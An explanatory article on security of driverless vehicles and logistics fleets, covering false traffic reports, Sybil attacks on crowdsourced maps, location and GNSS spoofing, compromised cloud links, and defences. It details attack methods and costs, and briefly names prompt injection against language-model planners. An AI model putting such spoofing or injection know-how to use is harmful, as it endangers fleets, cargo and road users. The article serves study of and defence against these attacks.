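# Security of Agent-Controlled Vehicles and Logistics: False Routes, False Positions and Compromised Cloud Links

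## How do software agents run vehicles, trucks and warehouse robots?

Agent-controlled vehicles are cars, trucks, delivery vans and warehouse robots directed by agents, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Some agents drive the vehicles, while others assign jobs, pick routes or allot aisles to robots. All of them depend on outside information, especially traffic reports, satellite positions and commands from a server. An attacker who can falsify that information may be able to misdirect or stop a vehicle without going near it.

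### One parcel, from order to doorstep

When a customer orders a kettle, the warehouse's fleet manager, the server that assigns tasks and paths to the robots, picks a robot and sends it to the right shelf. In a common arrangement described by Keith and La (2024) in *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment*, a human picker meets the robot there and lifts the item onto it. Warehouses divide the work this way because robots still have trouble grasping objects of varied shape, and people tire from walking the length of a warehouse all day.

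Once staff have packed the kettle, the dispatcher books the parcel onto a truck for the long haul. The dispatcher is the software that assigns jobs and routes to a fleet's vehicles. On some roads, the truck has nobody behind the wheel. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that makes a driving system for heavy trucks, has a commercial network of ten driverless routes across the southern United States, according to AutoTechInsight's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks for 10 US Sun Belt routes*.

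Small driverless vans can carry parcels for the last few kilometres. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) describes a courier in Foshan, in southern China, who loads sacks of parcels into a van about the size of a golf cart and taps "depart" on his phone. The van, made by the Chinese company Neolix, drives 3 kilometres in ordinary traffic to a neighbourhood parcel station. The trip takes about 20 minutes and includes traffic lights, a speed bump and a narrow lane. "Once it's set, I don't have to watch it all the way," the courier said of the route. Another courier can then carry the parcels to customers' doors.

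The journey is a composite, since the driverless trucks here are American and the vans are Chinese. People are also still involved at every handover. Browning (2026) points out in *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* that automating the drive does not remove the need for someone to load, unload and hand over the goods. Those people are also the most likely to notice when a vehicle doesn't arrive. Between handovers, often only other software is monitoring the vehicle.

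### Five layers of control

Each leg of the kettle's trip involves five layers of control. Makers draw the boundaries between layers differently, and some trained systems merge two or three layers into one, but the division helps show where outside data enters. The rates below are typical orders of magnitude, not any one maker's specification.

| Layer | What it settles | What it takes from outside | How often |
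|---|---|---|---|
| Job assignment | Which vehicle takes which job | Orders; each vehicle's reported position, load and battery level | With each new order, or every few seconds to minutes |
| Route choice | Which roads or aisles to use | Maps, traffic speeds, road closures | Traffic every minute or so; maps every few days or weeks |
| Localisation | Where the vehicle is | Satellite signals, landmarks, the shapes of nearby walls and kerbs | Satellite fixes 1 to 10 times a second; laser scans 10 to 20 times a second |
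| Local driving | Path and speed over the next few seconds | Camera, radar and lidar views of the surroundings | 10 or more times a second |
| Actuation | Steering angle, braking, motor power | Normally nothing directly; it takes orders from the layer above and readings from the wheels and motors | 50 or more times a second |

Job assignment is, at its simplest, a problem of minimising a sum. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost, say in minutes, of sending vehicle $i$ to job $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if that vehicle gets that job and 0 if it does not. The dispatcher searches for the values of $x_{ij}$ that make

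$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

as small as possible, on condition that every job goes to exactly one vehicle and no vehicle gets two jobs at once. Real dispatchers add delivery windows, charging times and much else. But the dispatcher cannot observe the costs $c_{ij}$. It computes them from reported positions and reported traffic. If a van's reported position is two minutes from a pickup and the van is really twenty minutes away, the arithmetic is still correct and the assignment is still wrong.

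Route choice has the same weakness. The software adds up the expected travel times along each possible route and picks the fastest, so a false report of a traffic jam can be enough to change the route.

Vehicles and robots work out their position through sensor fusion, which combines satellite, inertial, wheel, camera and lidar data into one estimate. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Outdoors, much of the absolute position comes from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, Galileo, BeiDou or GLONASS. Satellites are of little use indoors. Keith and La report that many warehouse robots instead build a map from the features around them and keep a probability distribution over their possible positions. Some lidar systems rely on reflectors fixed in the building, and damage to those reflectors can cause errors in the robot's position estimate.

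The software plans local driving over a much shorter period. According to Trucking Dive, Aurora says that its newest computer and long-range lidar together give its trucks more than 34 seconds of reaction time at highway speeds, which at 65 miles an hour is nearly a kilometre of road. That is ample warning of a stalled car, but it doesn't protect against a false destination, because a truck can drive safely and lawfully to the wrong address.

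A robot's fastest reactions often depend least on the network. Keith and La describe a laser safety scanner for warehouse robots with a response time of 67 milliseconds. At 2 metres a second, the highest speed in their comparison of commercial models, a robot moves about 13 centimetres in that time. Such a scanner can keep a robot from running into someone even when an attacker has used the fleet manager to send it down the wrong aisle, provided the attacker has not also gained access to the robot's own safety settings.

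*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, traces how errors spread through systems of this kind. In its account, errors start in perception, where a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous action. In logistics, a false job can also enter at the top and be carried out correctly by every layer beneath, a problem that better cameras and driving software do little to solve.

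### Three kinds of agent, and where they work

Optimisation software does most of the assigning and routing. It searches for the cheapest plan under rules written by programmers and doesn't need a trained model. In warehouses, fleet management software does this work. MiRFleet, a commercial product that Keith and La examine, handles up to 100 robots and controls traffic where their paths cross. On the road, Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026) reports that 837 autonomous logistics vehicles were serving 2,890 routes in the city in July 2026. That is between three and four routes per vehicle, so even where every route is fixed, a person or program must keep deciding which vehicle runs which route next.

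Trained driving systems handle much or all of localisation and local driving. Engineers train neural networks on recorded driving to turn sensor readings into a safe path. Neolix is putting part of its latest funding into "end-to-end" models, in which a single network does most of the processing from sensor input to driving decision. Browning reports the company's reasoning that a larger fleet yields more driving data, which improves the software, lowers costs and so allows a larger fleet. As a side effect, thousands of vehicles come to share much the same model and any weaknesses it has.

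These systems are now widely used commercially, most of all in China. Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China's Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers* gives a trade association's count of about 47,000 driverless delivery vehicles in the country at the end of March 2026, up from 35,000 three months earlier. China Daily reports that the State Post Bureau put the number at just over 6,000 at the end of 2024, though the bureau and the association may count differently. Zelos, an affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba, had 53% of the market in March, and Neolix had 36%, or 17,000 vehicles. By October, Neolix claimed to have more than 30,000 vehicles, but that figure covers more than 20 countries and regions.

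These fleets are large, but they carry only 0.7% of China's express parcels, according to Yicai Global. If every van stopped, deliveries nationwide would barely change, but those in a single neighbourhood might be disrupted. At one parcel station in Hangzhou, China Daily found more than 20 driverless vehicles handling over 30% of deliveries, each carrying at least 1,500 parcels a day.

Driverless trucks are far fewer. Trucking Dive reports that in July 2026 Aurora expected to have 20 to 25 in service in the third quarter and more than 200 by the end of the year. The second forecast would require roughly an eightfold rise within a few months. Aurora (2026) also reports hundreds of thousands of driverless miles without a collision that it attributes to its system. This accident record does not show how the trucks would fare against deliberate interference.

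Robotaxis carry passengers rather than parcels, but they rely on the same layers and have a longer public record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles its cars drive there are without a passenger, so, as in a driverless delivery van, no one is aboard to question an unexpected turn.

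Language-model planners are the newest kind of agent. A language model takes a goal in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and calls other software to carry them out. For example, it might read a customer's email, look up the shipment and ask the dispatcher for a later slot. The commercial use of these planners in logistics is much harder to measure than the number of vans. Li and colleagues still class robots that have persistent memory and use software tools as future systems. For now, a language-model planner is more likely to be used in the office, handling messages and bookings while other software does the driving. It can still cause harm, because a booking can send a truck somewhere. It also has its own weakness, prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an unauthorised source as an instruction.

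### The link to the cloud

Each of these vehicles depends on a vehicle-to-cloud link, the connection over which it reports its state and receives commands, maps and software. The oldest part of that link is telematics, an on-board unit and a back-end service that report a vehicle's position and condition and relay remote commands. Haulage firms used telematics long before there were driverless trucks. The on-board unit works out its position from satellites, often with help from a gyroscope and the wheel counter. It sends that position over a mobile or satellite network, together with readings from the engine and the cargo space. The back-end service stores the reports for the whole fleet in one database, which would be as useful to a thief as it is to a dispatcher.

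Newer vehicles also receive over-the-air updates, which are software updates delivered through the network connection. A maker can repair or break thousands of vehicles overnight with these updates.

A system should make two separate checks before it lets a request move a vehicle. Authentication establishes who sent the request, and authorisation decides whether that sender may have it carried out on that vehicle. A system can authenticate a sender correctly and still fail at authorisation, for instance by letting a real customer with a valid password unlock a stranger's van. Commercial pressure may make authorisation harder. Yicai Global quotes a manager at the vehicle maker SAIC Maxus who suggests that one van could carry orders for the retailer JD.com by day and for the courier firm SF Express by night. The server would then have to accept each company's commands only during that company's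 hours.

Remote assistance also uses the link. Staff respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for help, usually without steering it. If a delivery lorry blocks the lane, for example, an assistant checks the camera images and confirms that the car may go round it, and the car's software does the driving. Stumpf notes that to expand, Waymo needs both more cars and such staff, whom the article calls teleoperators.

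When neither the software nor an assistant can resolve a situation, the vehicle should reach its minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot safely continue. It may stop on the hard shoulder of a motorway or at the kerb in a city, or in the traffic lane if it cannot reach the kerb. This is sensible for one vehicle, but attackers can exploit it, since it is generally easier to trigger a stop than to steer the vehicle somewhere. If a shared fault stops many vehicles at once, they block traffic, as robotaxis did in Wuhan and San Francisco.

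### Where attackers get in, and what they want

An attacker who stays away from the vehicle has three main points of attack:

- Route data. False traffic reports, map entries or orders cause a vehicle or a whole fleet to take a route of the attacker's choosing, which is route manipulation.
- Position. Jamming drowns satellite signals in radio noise, so that a receiver loses its position. Spoofing supplies counterfeit signals, so that a receiver or sensor reports a false position or object. Both damage navigation integrity, the degree to which a position deserves trust, including the ability to warn in time when it does not.
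- The cloud link. An intruder with a stolen password, or with access to a badly protected server, can send commands that look like the operator's own.

An attack spreads further when it reaches something the whole fleet shares rather than something that belongs to one vehicle. A jammer in a lay-by affects only the receivers within its range, and the effect fades as the truck drives on, whereas a false closure in a traffic feed reaches every vehicle that plans its route from that feed, wherever it is. On the cloud link, one customer's stolen login may expose one van, while an administrator's login, or the key used to approve software updates, may expose the whole fleet. If Zelos and Neolix each run a common service for their vehicles, then given their market shares, a serious flaw in either service could affect a third or more of China's driverless vans.

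Attackers have different goals. Thieves want the cargo, extortionists want payment for letting a stopped fleet move again, and states want to disrupt an adversary's transport. Pranksters want attention, which they can get by disrupting robotaxis on a public street. Insiders, such as a dismissed employee whose password still works, may want revenge. A thief gains most from falsifying the position or orders of a single truck, so that it goes off course while every screen in the office looks normal. An extortionist needs a stoppage too large and visible for the operator to wait out, and so will target systems the whole fleet shares.

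## How can false traffic and location data misdirect a fleet?

Route-planning software treats a road network as a graph, with junctions as nodes and stretches of road as edges. Each edge has a weight, the estimated time a vehicle needs to drive it, and the fastest route is the one with the smallest total weight. Exact algorithms have found this route quickly since the 1950s, so the search is rarely the weak point. The weights are more exposed because many come from phones, road sensors and other vehicles outside the fleet operator's control.

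### The cheapest set of false reports

Suppose a thief wants trucks travelling from a depot to a customer to pass an isolated lay-by. The thief needs the smallest set of false reports that makes the route past the lay-by look the shortest. *PATHATTACK* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who removes roads from the map, as a false closure does. The same team's *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (2021) covers an attacker who makes roads look slower, as a false traffic jam does.

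For false jams, let $w_e$ be the honest estimate for road $e$ and $\delta_e$ the false delay added to it. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta \ge 0} \sum_e \delta_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e \in p}(w_e+\delta_e) \;\ge\; \sum_{e \in p^*}(w_e+\delta_e) + m$$

for every other route $p$ from $s$ to $t$, where $m$ is a small margin that rules out ties. In words, the attacker adds as little delay as possible while making every competing route at least $m$ minutes slower than the target.

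An attacker who wants to steer a vehicle onto route $p^*$ using the least false delay adds none to $p^*$ itself. A minute of false delay on $p^*$ makes it a minute longer and makes any competing route at most a minute longer, so it cannot help make $p^*$ the fastest. The attacker puts all the false delay on the competing routes, ideally on roads that several of them share. A defender who looks for suspicious reports may therefore find none on the road where the thief is waiting.

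Even a small network can have too many competing routes to list. If 20 junctions all connect directly to one another, about $6.4 \times 10^{15}$ routes from $s$ to $t$ pass through every junction. Miller and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a handful of routes. It solves the problem for those, runs an ordinary route planner on the altered map, adds any route that still beats the target, and repeats until none does. Because all the conditions are linear, an attacker can solve the problem in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the map. In most tests on artificial and real networks, including the roads of Pennsylvania, the method needed 25% to more than 50% less false delay than a simple greedy attack.

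False closures are harder to optimise, because a road is either open or shut. *PATHATTACK* proves this version of the problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2022) also proves it APX-hard, which means that unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer arbitrarily close to the optimum. The same holds for an attacker who wants to force traffic over a particular road or through a particular junction.

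These proofs concern the worst case, so they offer defenders little reassurance. The approximation method in *PATHATTACK* found the optimal attack in over 98% of more than 20,000 experiments, and on road networks a simple greedy method did nearly as well.

Both models assume that the attacker knows the full map and every weight, that there is a single trip, and that the true weights stay fixed while vehicles move. The last assumption is reasonable for one truck, but a large fleet can fill the road it is sent down, which changes the weights.

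### What one false report costs a fleet

In an invented example, a fleet has to send 100 vehicles across town. The main road takes 20 minutes, however many vehicles use it. A detour takes 26 minutes plus 0.1 minutes for each vehicle diverted onto it. An attacker reports a false 7-minute delay on the main road, so the road appears to take 27 minutes.

A dispatcher that ignores the congestion its own vehicles cause compares 27 minutes with the 26 minutes the detour takes when empty, and diverts all 100 vehicles. The detour then takes $26 + 0.1 \times 100 = 36$ minutes. Each vehicle loses 16 minutes, and the fleet loses 1,600 vehicle-minutes.

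A dispatcher that allows for congestion stops diverting vehicles once the detour looks no faster than the main road. That happens when $26 + 0.1n = 27$, so $n = 10$. Those 10 vehicles lose 7 minutes each, a total of 70 vehicle-minutes, and the other 90 arrive on time. The same false report delays the first fleet about 23 times as much as this one. A dispatcher that minimised the fleet's total expected time would divert only 5 vehicles and lose 32.5 vehicle-minutes.

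Allowing for congestion helps less as the false delay grows:

| False delay on the main road | Loss if the dispatcher ignores congestion | Loss if it allows for congestion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 7 minutes | 1,600 vehicle-minutes (100 diverted) | 70 (10 diverted) |
| 10 minutes | 1,600 (100 diverted) | 400 (40 diverted) |
| 16 minutes | 1,600 (100 diverted) | 1,600 (100 diverted) |

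An attacker can also make a slow road look fast. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) models false travel times that make routes through a city's most central roads look quicker than they are. An operator should find this easier to detect than a false traffic jam, because every misdirected vehicle drives the road and measures its true speed, while vehicles sent around a false jam never reach the road to show that it is clear.

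*Deceptive Directions*, a student poster at Purdue University (Bedi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough estimate of how much false traffic data could delay a trip from O'Hare Airport to downtown Chicago. The trip took 32 minutes without an attack, 45 with a simulated traffic jam and 53 with a simulated road closure, increases of 41% and 66%. These are shortest-path calculations for one trip and don't model a fleet or how other drivers would respond.

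The closure figure is a better guide than the jam figure to what a false report can do. If both scenarios affect the same stretch of road, the best route around it takes 53 minutes, so a 45-minute trip must go through the jam. If that jam is false, the driver still arrives in 32 minutes and only the predicted time is wrong.

### Fake drivers, real phones and false orders

In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many false identities to look like many independent users. Traffic apps are an obvious target because they estimate road speeds from the positions phones report, and a program can report any position.

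Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, carried out the first such attack on Waze, a navigation app with more than 50 million users at the time. They ran the app on emulated phones and simulated driving them around the Technion campus in Haifa, Israel. Parked fake cars produced no jam. Slow ones didn't either at first, apparently because Waze measured congestion against a road's earlier speeds and campus traffic was always slow. Once the team accounted for this, 15 fake cars were enough to create a false jam. Waze changed its suggested route from a 1.5-kilometre road that took 3 minutes to a 1.6-kilometre one that took 4. The new route was only a minute slower, but the experiment showed that false positions could change the route Waze suggested.

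Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, carried out the attack with far fewer resources by replacing the emulated phones with short scripts that imitated the app's messages. They ran 1,000 fake cars from one server. To avoid misleading real drivers, they tested on deserted roads in the early morning hours, mainly in rural Texas, and stopped if a real user came near.

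On an empty road, one slow fake car was enough to create a jam. Where honest drivers are also reporting, the fake cars have to outvote them. By mixing slow and fast groups of their own fake cars, the team inferred how Waze combined conflicting speeds:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}}\,N_{\text{maj}} + \bar{S}\,N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group and $\bar{S}$ is the average speed of all cars. Suppose three fake cars report 10 miles an hour and two honest ones report 30. The average is 18 miles an hour, but the rule gives 13.2. A rule like this limits the effect of an occasional faulty phone, but it also gives the most influence to whoever supplies the most phones. In a 50-minute test, three slow fake cars kept a jam on the map even though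 two fast fake cars, standing in for honest drivers, passed every ten minutes.

False reports of accidents, roadworks and objects on the road spread from Waze to Google Maps in about two minutes, but the false jams did not.

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert used real phones instead. In 2020 he published a video of a handcart carrying 99 smartphones through the city's streets while Google Maps turned them from green to red. Each phone had its own SIM card and Google account, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), and gathering the phones took more than a year of planning. Others later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

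Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), which draws on an interview with Weckert, reports that the trick worked only while the cart kept moving. If a vehicle drove past at normal speed, Google Maps showed normal traffic again, despite the data from the 99 phones. Under the rule inferred for Waze, the phones' data would have prevailed.

An attacker can also misdirect a fleet by creating false jobs, without altering the traffic data. On the morning of 1 September 2022, someone used bulk orders on Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing app, to send several dozen drivers to the same part of Moscow. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022) reports that traffic on part of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road, stood still for about 40 minutes. Accounts linked to the hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility.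 The dispatcher may have chosen a good route for every taxi, but to a false destination. The human drivers followed the orders because each one looked ordinary on its own.

The companies have changed their services since these demonstrations. By the second Waze study, the newest version of the app required a text message to confirm a new account, which the 2014 version had not. The researchers still found ways around this. In April 2016, Waze stopped collecting positions from users who were not driving and began to hide where trips started and ended. This made people harder to follow, but it did not stop fake cars from reporting fake speeds. After the Moscow incident, Yandex said it had reworked its routing algorithm.

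None of the demonstrations shows how these services would respond in 2026, but researchers still take the threat seriously. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) call crowdsourced navigation increasingly vulnerable and study attackers who adapt to whatever detector they face. Some vehicles also no longer have a driver who can see that the road is open and ignore the app. A driverless delivery van will take the detour unless its operator has programmed it to check whether the detour is needed.

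### False positions and the dispatcher

An attacker can falsify the vehicle positions a dispatcher uses by spoofing a vehicle's satellite receiver or by altering the vehicle's position report on its way to the server.

Yang, Estornell and Vorobeychik, in *Location Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Fleets* (2023), simulated attacks that give the vehicle itself a false location. They assumed spoofing was possible and asked where an attacker with only a few transmitters should put them. In the simulation, a car that passes a transmitter at one junction computes that it is at another and makes the turn that would be correct there. The map covered the Manhattan streets within 500 or 1,000 metres of 350 Fifth Avenue, with Friday rush-hour speeds from Uber data.

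The results depended heavily on where the devices were placed. On the larger map, with each device fixed in place and always producing the same false position, one well-placed device added 11% to the travel time of a single car but only 2% to that of a five-car fleet. Five devices added 50% for five cars, and ten added 72% for twenty. Devices placed at random added at most 2%. The undisturbed trips lasted only about four minutes, so 50% is roughly two extra minutes. When the devices could move, for instance on drones, and passengers kept requesting new rides, the researchers report that delays increased by 100 to 180%.

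Finding the device placement that causes the most delay is NP-hard, even against one car. But if the attacker only wants passengers dropped off in the wrong place, and the devices are fixed, a simple procedure finds the best placement. It finds junctions that many cars with the same destination pass through, and makes each one appear to be that destination. Cars carrying parcels would be vulnerable to the same attack.

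The model favours the attacker. It assumes that the attacker knows where every fleet car is and where it is going, perhaps through a separate break-in at the operator, and that a car accepts the false position without checking it against its cameras or wheel sensors. The simulation holds congestion fixed, so it leaves out the jams that misdirected cars would cause. The percentages are best read as estimates of what a few devices could do to a fleet that relies on satellites alone for positioning.

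Samaddar and Easwaran (2024), in *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks*, look at reports altered on the way to the server. In their example, a firm rents out electric cars from charging stations and lets customers return them to any station. The server regularly predicts how many cars each station will need and how many it will have, counting parked cars and those on their way. If a station is likely to run short, the server changes prices to encourage customers to return cars there.

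An attacker with a radio near a target car intercepts its position report and sends a false one in its place. The car's own navigation stays correct, and its driver notices nothing. But the server may list the car as about to arrive at a station when it is across town, and leave that station empty while customers wait.

The proposed defence compares each report with the one before it:

$$E = \frac{\text{distance between the two reported positions}}{\text{speed limit} \times \text{time between the reports}}$$

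If $E$ exceeds 1, the car has apparently moved faster than the road allows. The server then requests a cryptographic tag on the car's next few messages, which proves that the sender holds the car's secret key. On 380 simulated trips in Singapore, $E$ stayed below 1 without an attack and rose above 1 as soon as an attack began.

This result is weaker than it sounds. In the paper's example, the attacker changes a longitude by four degrees, or more than 400 kilometres near the equator. A patient attacker would instead move the false position along real roads at a legal speed. At 50 kilometres an hour, the reported position of a parked car could drift 8 kilometres in ten minutes without $E$ reaching 1, so the server would never request a tag. The simulation also had no traffic. A real driver who broke the speed limit could set off a false alarm.

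Tagging every message would close this gap if the tag covered the position and the time as well as the car's identity. In Samaddar and Easwaran's experiment, the tag covered only the identity, so an attacker could copy it onto a false position. They reject tagging every message because of the load on the network, although they measured that a tag takes 0.3 milliseconds to compute and still fits in a single transmission. Tagging would not protect against spoofing at the vehicle, because the car would then produce a valid tag for a false position.

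### Defences and where they fail

A car simulated by a script has no physical location, so a traffic service could require proof that each device is where it claims to be. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested comparing each phone's reported position with the location of the mobile mast it is using. An attacker would then need SIM cards and equipment near the target road.

Wang and colleagues designed a way to detect fake cars without relying on phone companies. The server asks one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and a nearby phone to repeat it back. On a highway, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. Over months, these encounters link honest drivers into a dense network, while fake cars connect only to one another and to the few real phones the attacker owns. The service starts from a few trusted places, such as hotels with known Wi-Fi, follows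 short random chains of encounters and flags the accounts that these chains seldom reach. In a simulation with 10,000 honest users, an attacker needed about 500 real phones to hide 1,000 fake cars.

Proof of presence therefore makes large attacks expensive. But it doesn't prove that a phone is in a car. Weckert's 99 phones would have passed a mast check because they really were on the street. On an empty road, an attacker may need very few phones. Honest drivers in remote areas might also look like fakes because they rarely meet anyone.

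Simpler filters are easier to get around. Wang and colleagues note that a service can check whether a report comes through a mobile network, but an attacker can buy a mobile data plan. If the service limits how often one account may report, the attacker can create more accounts. If it throws out all contradictory reports, an attacker can leave it without usable data by contradicting the honest ones.

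A fleet operator can better check outside traffic data by comparing it with the speeds of its own vehicles. In the worked example, the dispatcher that allows for congestion still has 90 vehicles on the main road, so it learns that the trip takes 20 minutes instead of 27 when the first one finishes. The dispatcher that ignores congestion has no vehicles left there, so the false report can go uncorrected for as long as the attacker keeps renewing it. Any operator could avoid this by always leaving a few vehicles on a road reported as slow. If the jam is real, those vehicles take 27 minutes, hardly more than they would on the detour. Testing a reported closure takes longer if the closure is real, because the truck has to turn round.

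The check fails when none of the fleet's vehicles are near the reported jam. This will often be the case for Aurora's driverless trucks, which are spread thinly over long routes. The check also fails if the attacker can falsify the fleet's own positions, so it depends on the tags and sensor checks that protect them.

Operators can also limit how much any one source can change a road's weight. In the worked example, a 5-minute limit would defeat the attack, because the detour is 6 minutes slower. The same limit would not help where two routes differ by only a minute. An attacker can also split a 7-minute delay into seven one-minute delays on successive stretches of road, so the limit has to apply to whole routes as well as single roads. An attacker with enough fake accounts can keep each one within the limit and still add the full delay. A tighter limit also makes the fleet slower to respond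 to the first honest report of a crash.

The same idea applies to orders. In Moscow, a dispatcher that counted the taxis it was already sending to one street could have held some back. It would also have to tell a false rush of orders from a real one, such as the rush after a football match.

In *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks*, Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2023) propose that the map service publish slightly altered travel times. If the service makes a likely target route look longer than it is, an attacker has to close more roads to make that route the shortest. Their heuristics often reduced the defender's losses to the minimum possible, although finding the best alterations is NP-hard when the defender's priority is to minimize the chance of an attack. The alterations give honest users longer trips or wrong arrival times, and the defender needs a fair idea of which routes an attacker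 might want.

The operator has to detect any false data that gets through. Eghtesad and colleagues treat detection as a game between an attacker, which adds false delays to slow traffic as much as possible, and a detector, which monitors the reported travel times and is penalized for false alarms. They train each repeatedly against the other's best strategies until neither can gain much by changing. A detector trained this way has to cope with attackers that a fixed alarm threshold would miss because they keep their false reports within the normal range.

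The trained detector did 14% better than the best alternative on a simplified map of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments, and 4% and 34% better on two artificial networks. The paper's main result is loosely worded, but the comparison with normal traffic suggests that the strongest attacker still increased total travel time by 24% to 38%. That attacker could see every vehicle's position and destination, so a real attacker would probably do less damage.

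The simulation also assumes that an alarm ends the attack at once. The authors suggest that in practice an operator would block untrusted reports and rely on roadside sensors and historical averages. Historical averages don't account for a new crash, so the fleet may drive into real jams while the alarm lasts. An attacker who cannot get a false report past the detector could still benefit from triggering the alarm on purpose.

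## How can a vehicle be made to misjudge where it is?

Yang and colleagues, who simulated an attack on Manhattan taxis, assumed that a transmitter near a junction can make a passing car compute the wrong position. How realistic this is depends on how the vehicle determines its position. A basic tracking unit may use only satellites, but a robotaxi usually also compares its lidar measurements with a stored map, so an attacker has to overcome more than one source of evidence.

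### How a receiver computes its position

A navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time at which each signal leaves. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, subtracts the departure time and multiplies the difference by the speed of light. With perfect clocks, the result would be the distance to the satellite. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap quartz clock that is wrong by an unknown amount $b$. Every measured travel time is therefore wrong by $b$, and every distance by $b$ times the speed of light $c$. Engineers call the measured distance a pseudorange:

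$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{s}_i\rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the receiver's position, $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the position of satellite $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise from the atmosphere, reflections off buildings and the receiver's electronics.

The equation's four unknowns are the three coordinates of $\mathbf{x}$ and the clock error $b$. Each satellite supplies one equation, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. With a perfect clock, three would be enough to locate a receiver near the ground. The fourth lets the receiver find the one clock correction that makes all the distances agree.

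Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes a measured distance by about 30 metres. An error that is the same for every satellite ends up in $b$, so the computed position shifts only when the errors differ between satellites. To move a car's computed position 30 metres east, a counterfeit signal from a satellite low in the east has to arrive about 100 nanoseconds early, and one from a satellite low in the west about 100 nanoseconds late. The signal from a satellite directly overhead hardly changes.

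For decades, nothing in the civil GPS signal prevented forgery. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (2018), note that GPS encrypts one of its codes for authorised military receivers and leaves the civil code open. Because the civil format is public, anyone can build a receiver or a transmitter that imitates a satellite. The genuine signals are also very faint after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, so a small transmitter nearby can easily produce a stronger one. Galileo now adds digital signatures to its open messages, which makes forgery harder but doesn't stop jamming.

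### Jamming, replay and takeover

Jamming blocks satellite signals with noise, so the attacker doesn't need to imitate them. A vehicle that loses its satellite position can navigate for a while with its wheel and inertial sensors, but their errors accumulate. The software can usually detect the loss and slow or stop the vehicle.

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine signals in one place and rebroadcasts them in another. The extra delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as part of its clock offset $b$ and computes the position of the recording antenna. The attacker doesn't have to forge or decode anything, so encryption alone is not a complete defence.

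Spoofing with newly generated signals can begin abruptly or gradually. In an abrupt takeover, strong false signals make the receiver lose the real satellites and lock on to the counterfeits. The reported position may vanish briefly and then jump. In a gradual takeover, the false signals start aligned with the real ones, slowly overpower them and then drift. Zeng and colleagues note that the gradual method avoids a sudden jump in signal strength but needs more expensive equipment that tracks the genuine signals at the victim's location. A gradual takeover is also harder to notice afterwards. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, explain that each false position can look plausible alone while the gap between the satellite track and the car's measured motion slowly widens.

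Zeng and colleagues tested the abrupt method on a phone in real cars in an empty car park in Chengdu, with permission from the local radio authority. A portable transmitter costing about $223 took an average of 35 seconds to take over the phone's position from under the back seat and 48 seconds from the boot. From a second parked car, it worked every time at up to 40 metres, failed in a fifth of attempts at 50 metres and never worked at 60. An attacker with such low-cost equipment therefore has to hide it in the vehicle or stay close behind.

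### What a false position does to a vehicle

The consequences of a position error depend on which part of the system uses the position. Navigation software can tolerate an error of a few metres, but an error of 100 metres may place the car at the wrong junction and cause a wrong turn, as in Yang and colleagues' simulation.

Lane keeping tolerates much less position error, and the danger comes from the car's own steering. If the software places the car a metre right of the lane's centre when it is actually centred, the controller steers a metre to the left. Spoofing can also falsify motion. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes attacks that make a stationary car appear to move, or a moving car appear stationary, which could cause sudden stops at junctions.

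Spoofed satellite signals can falsify a dispatcher's record of where a vehicle is without affecting how it drives. This can happen when a truck navigates with lidar and cameras but a separate telematics unit reports its position from satellites alone.

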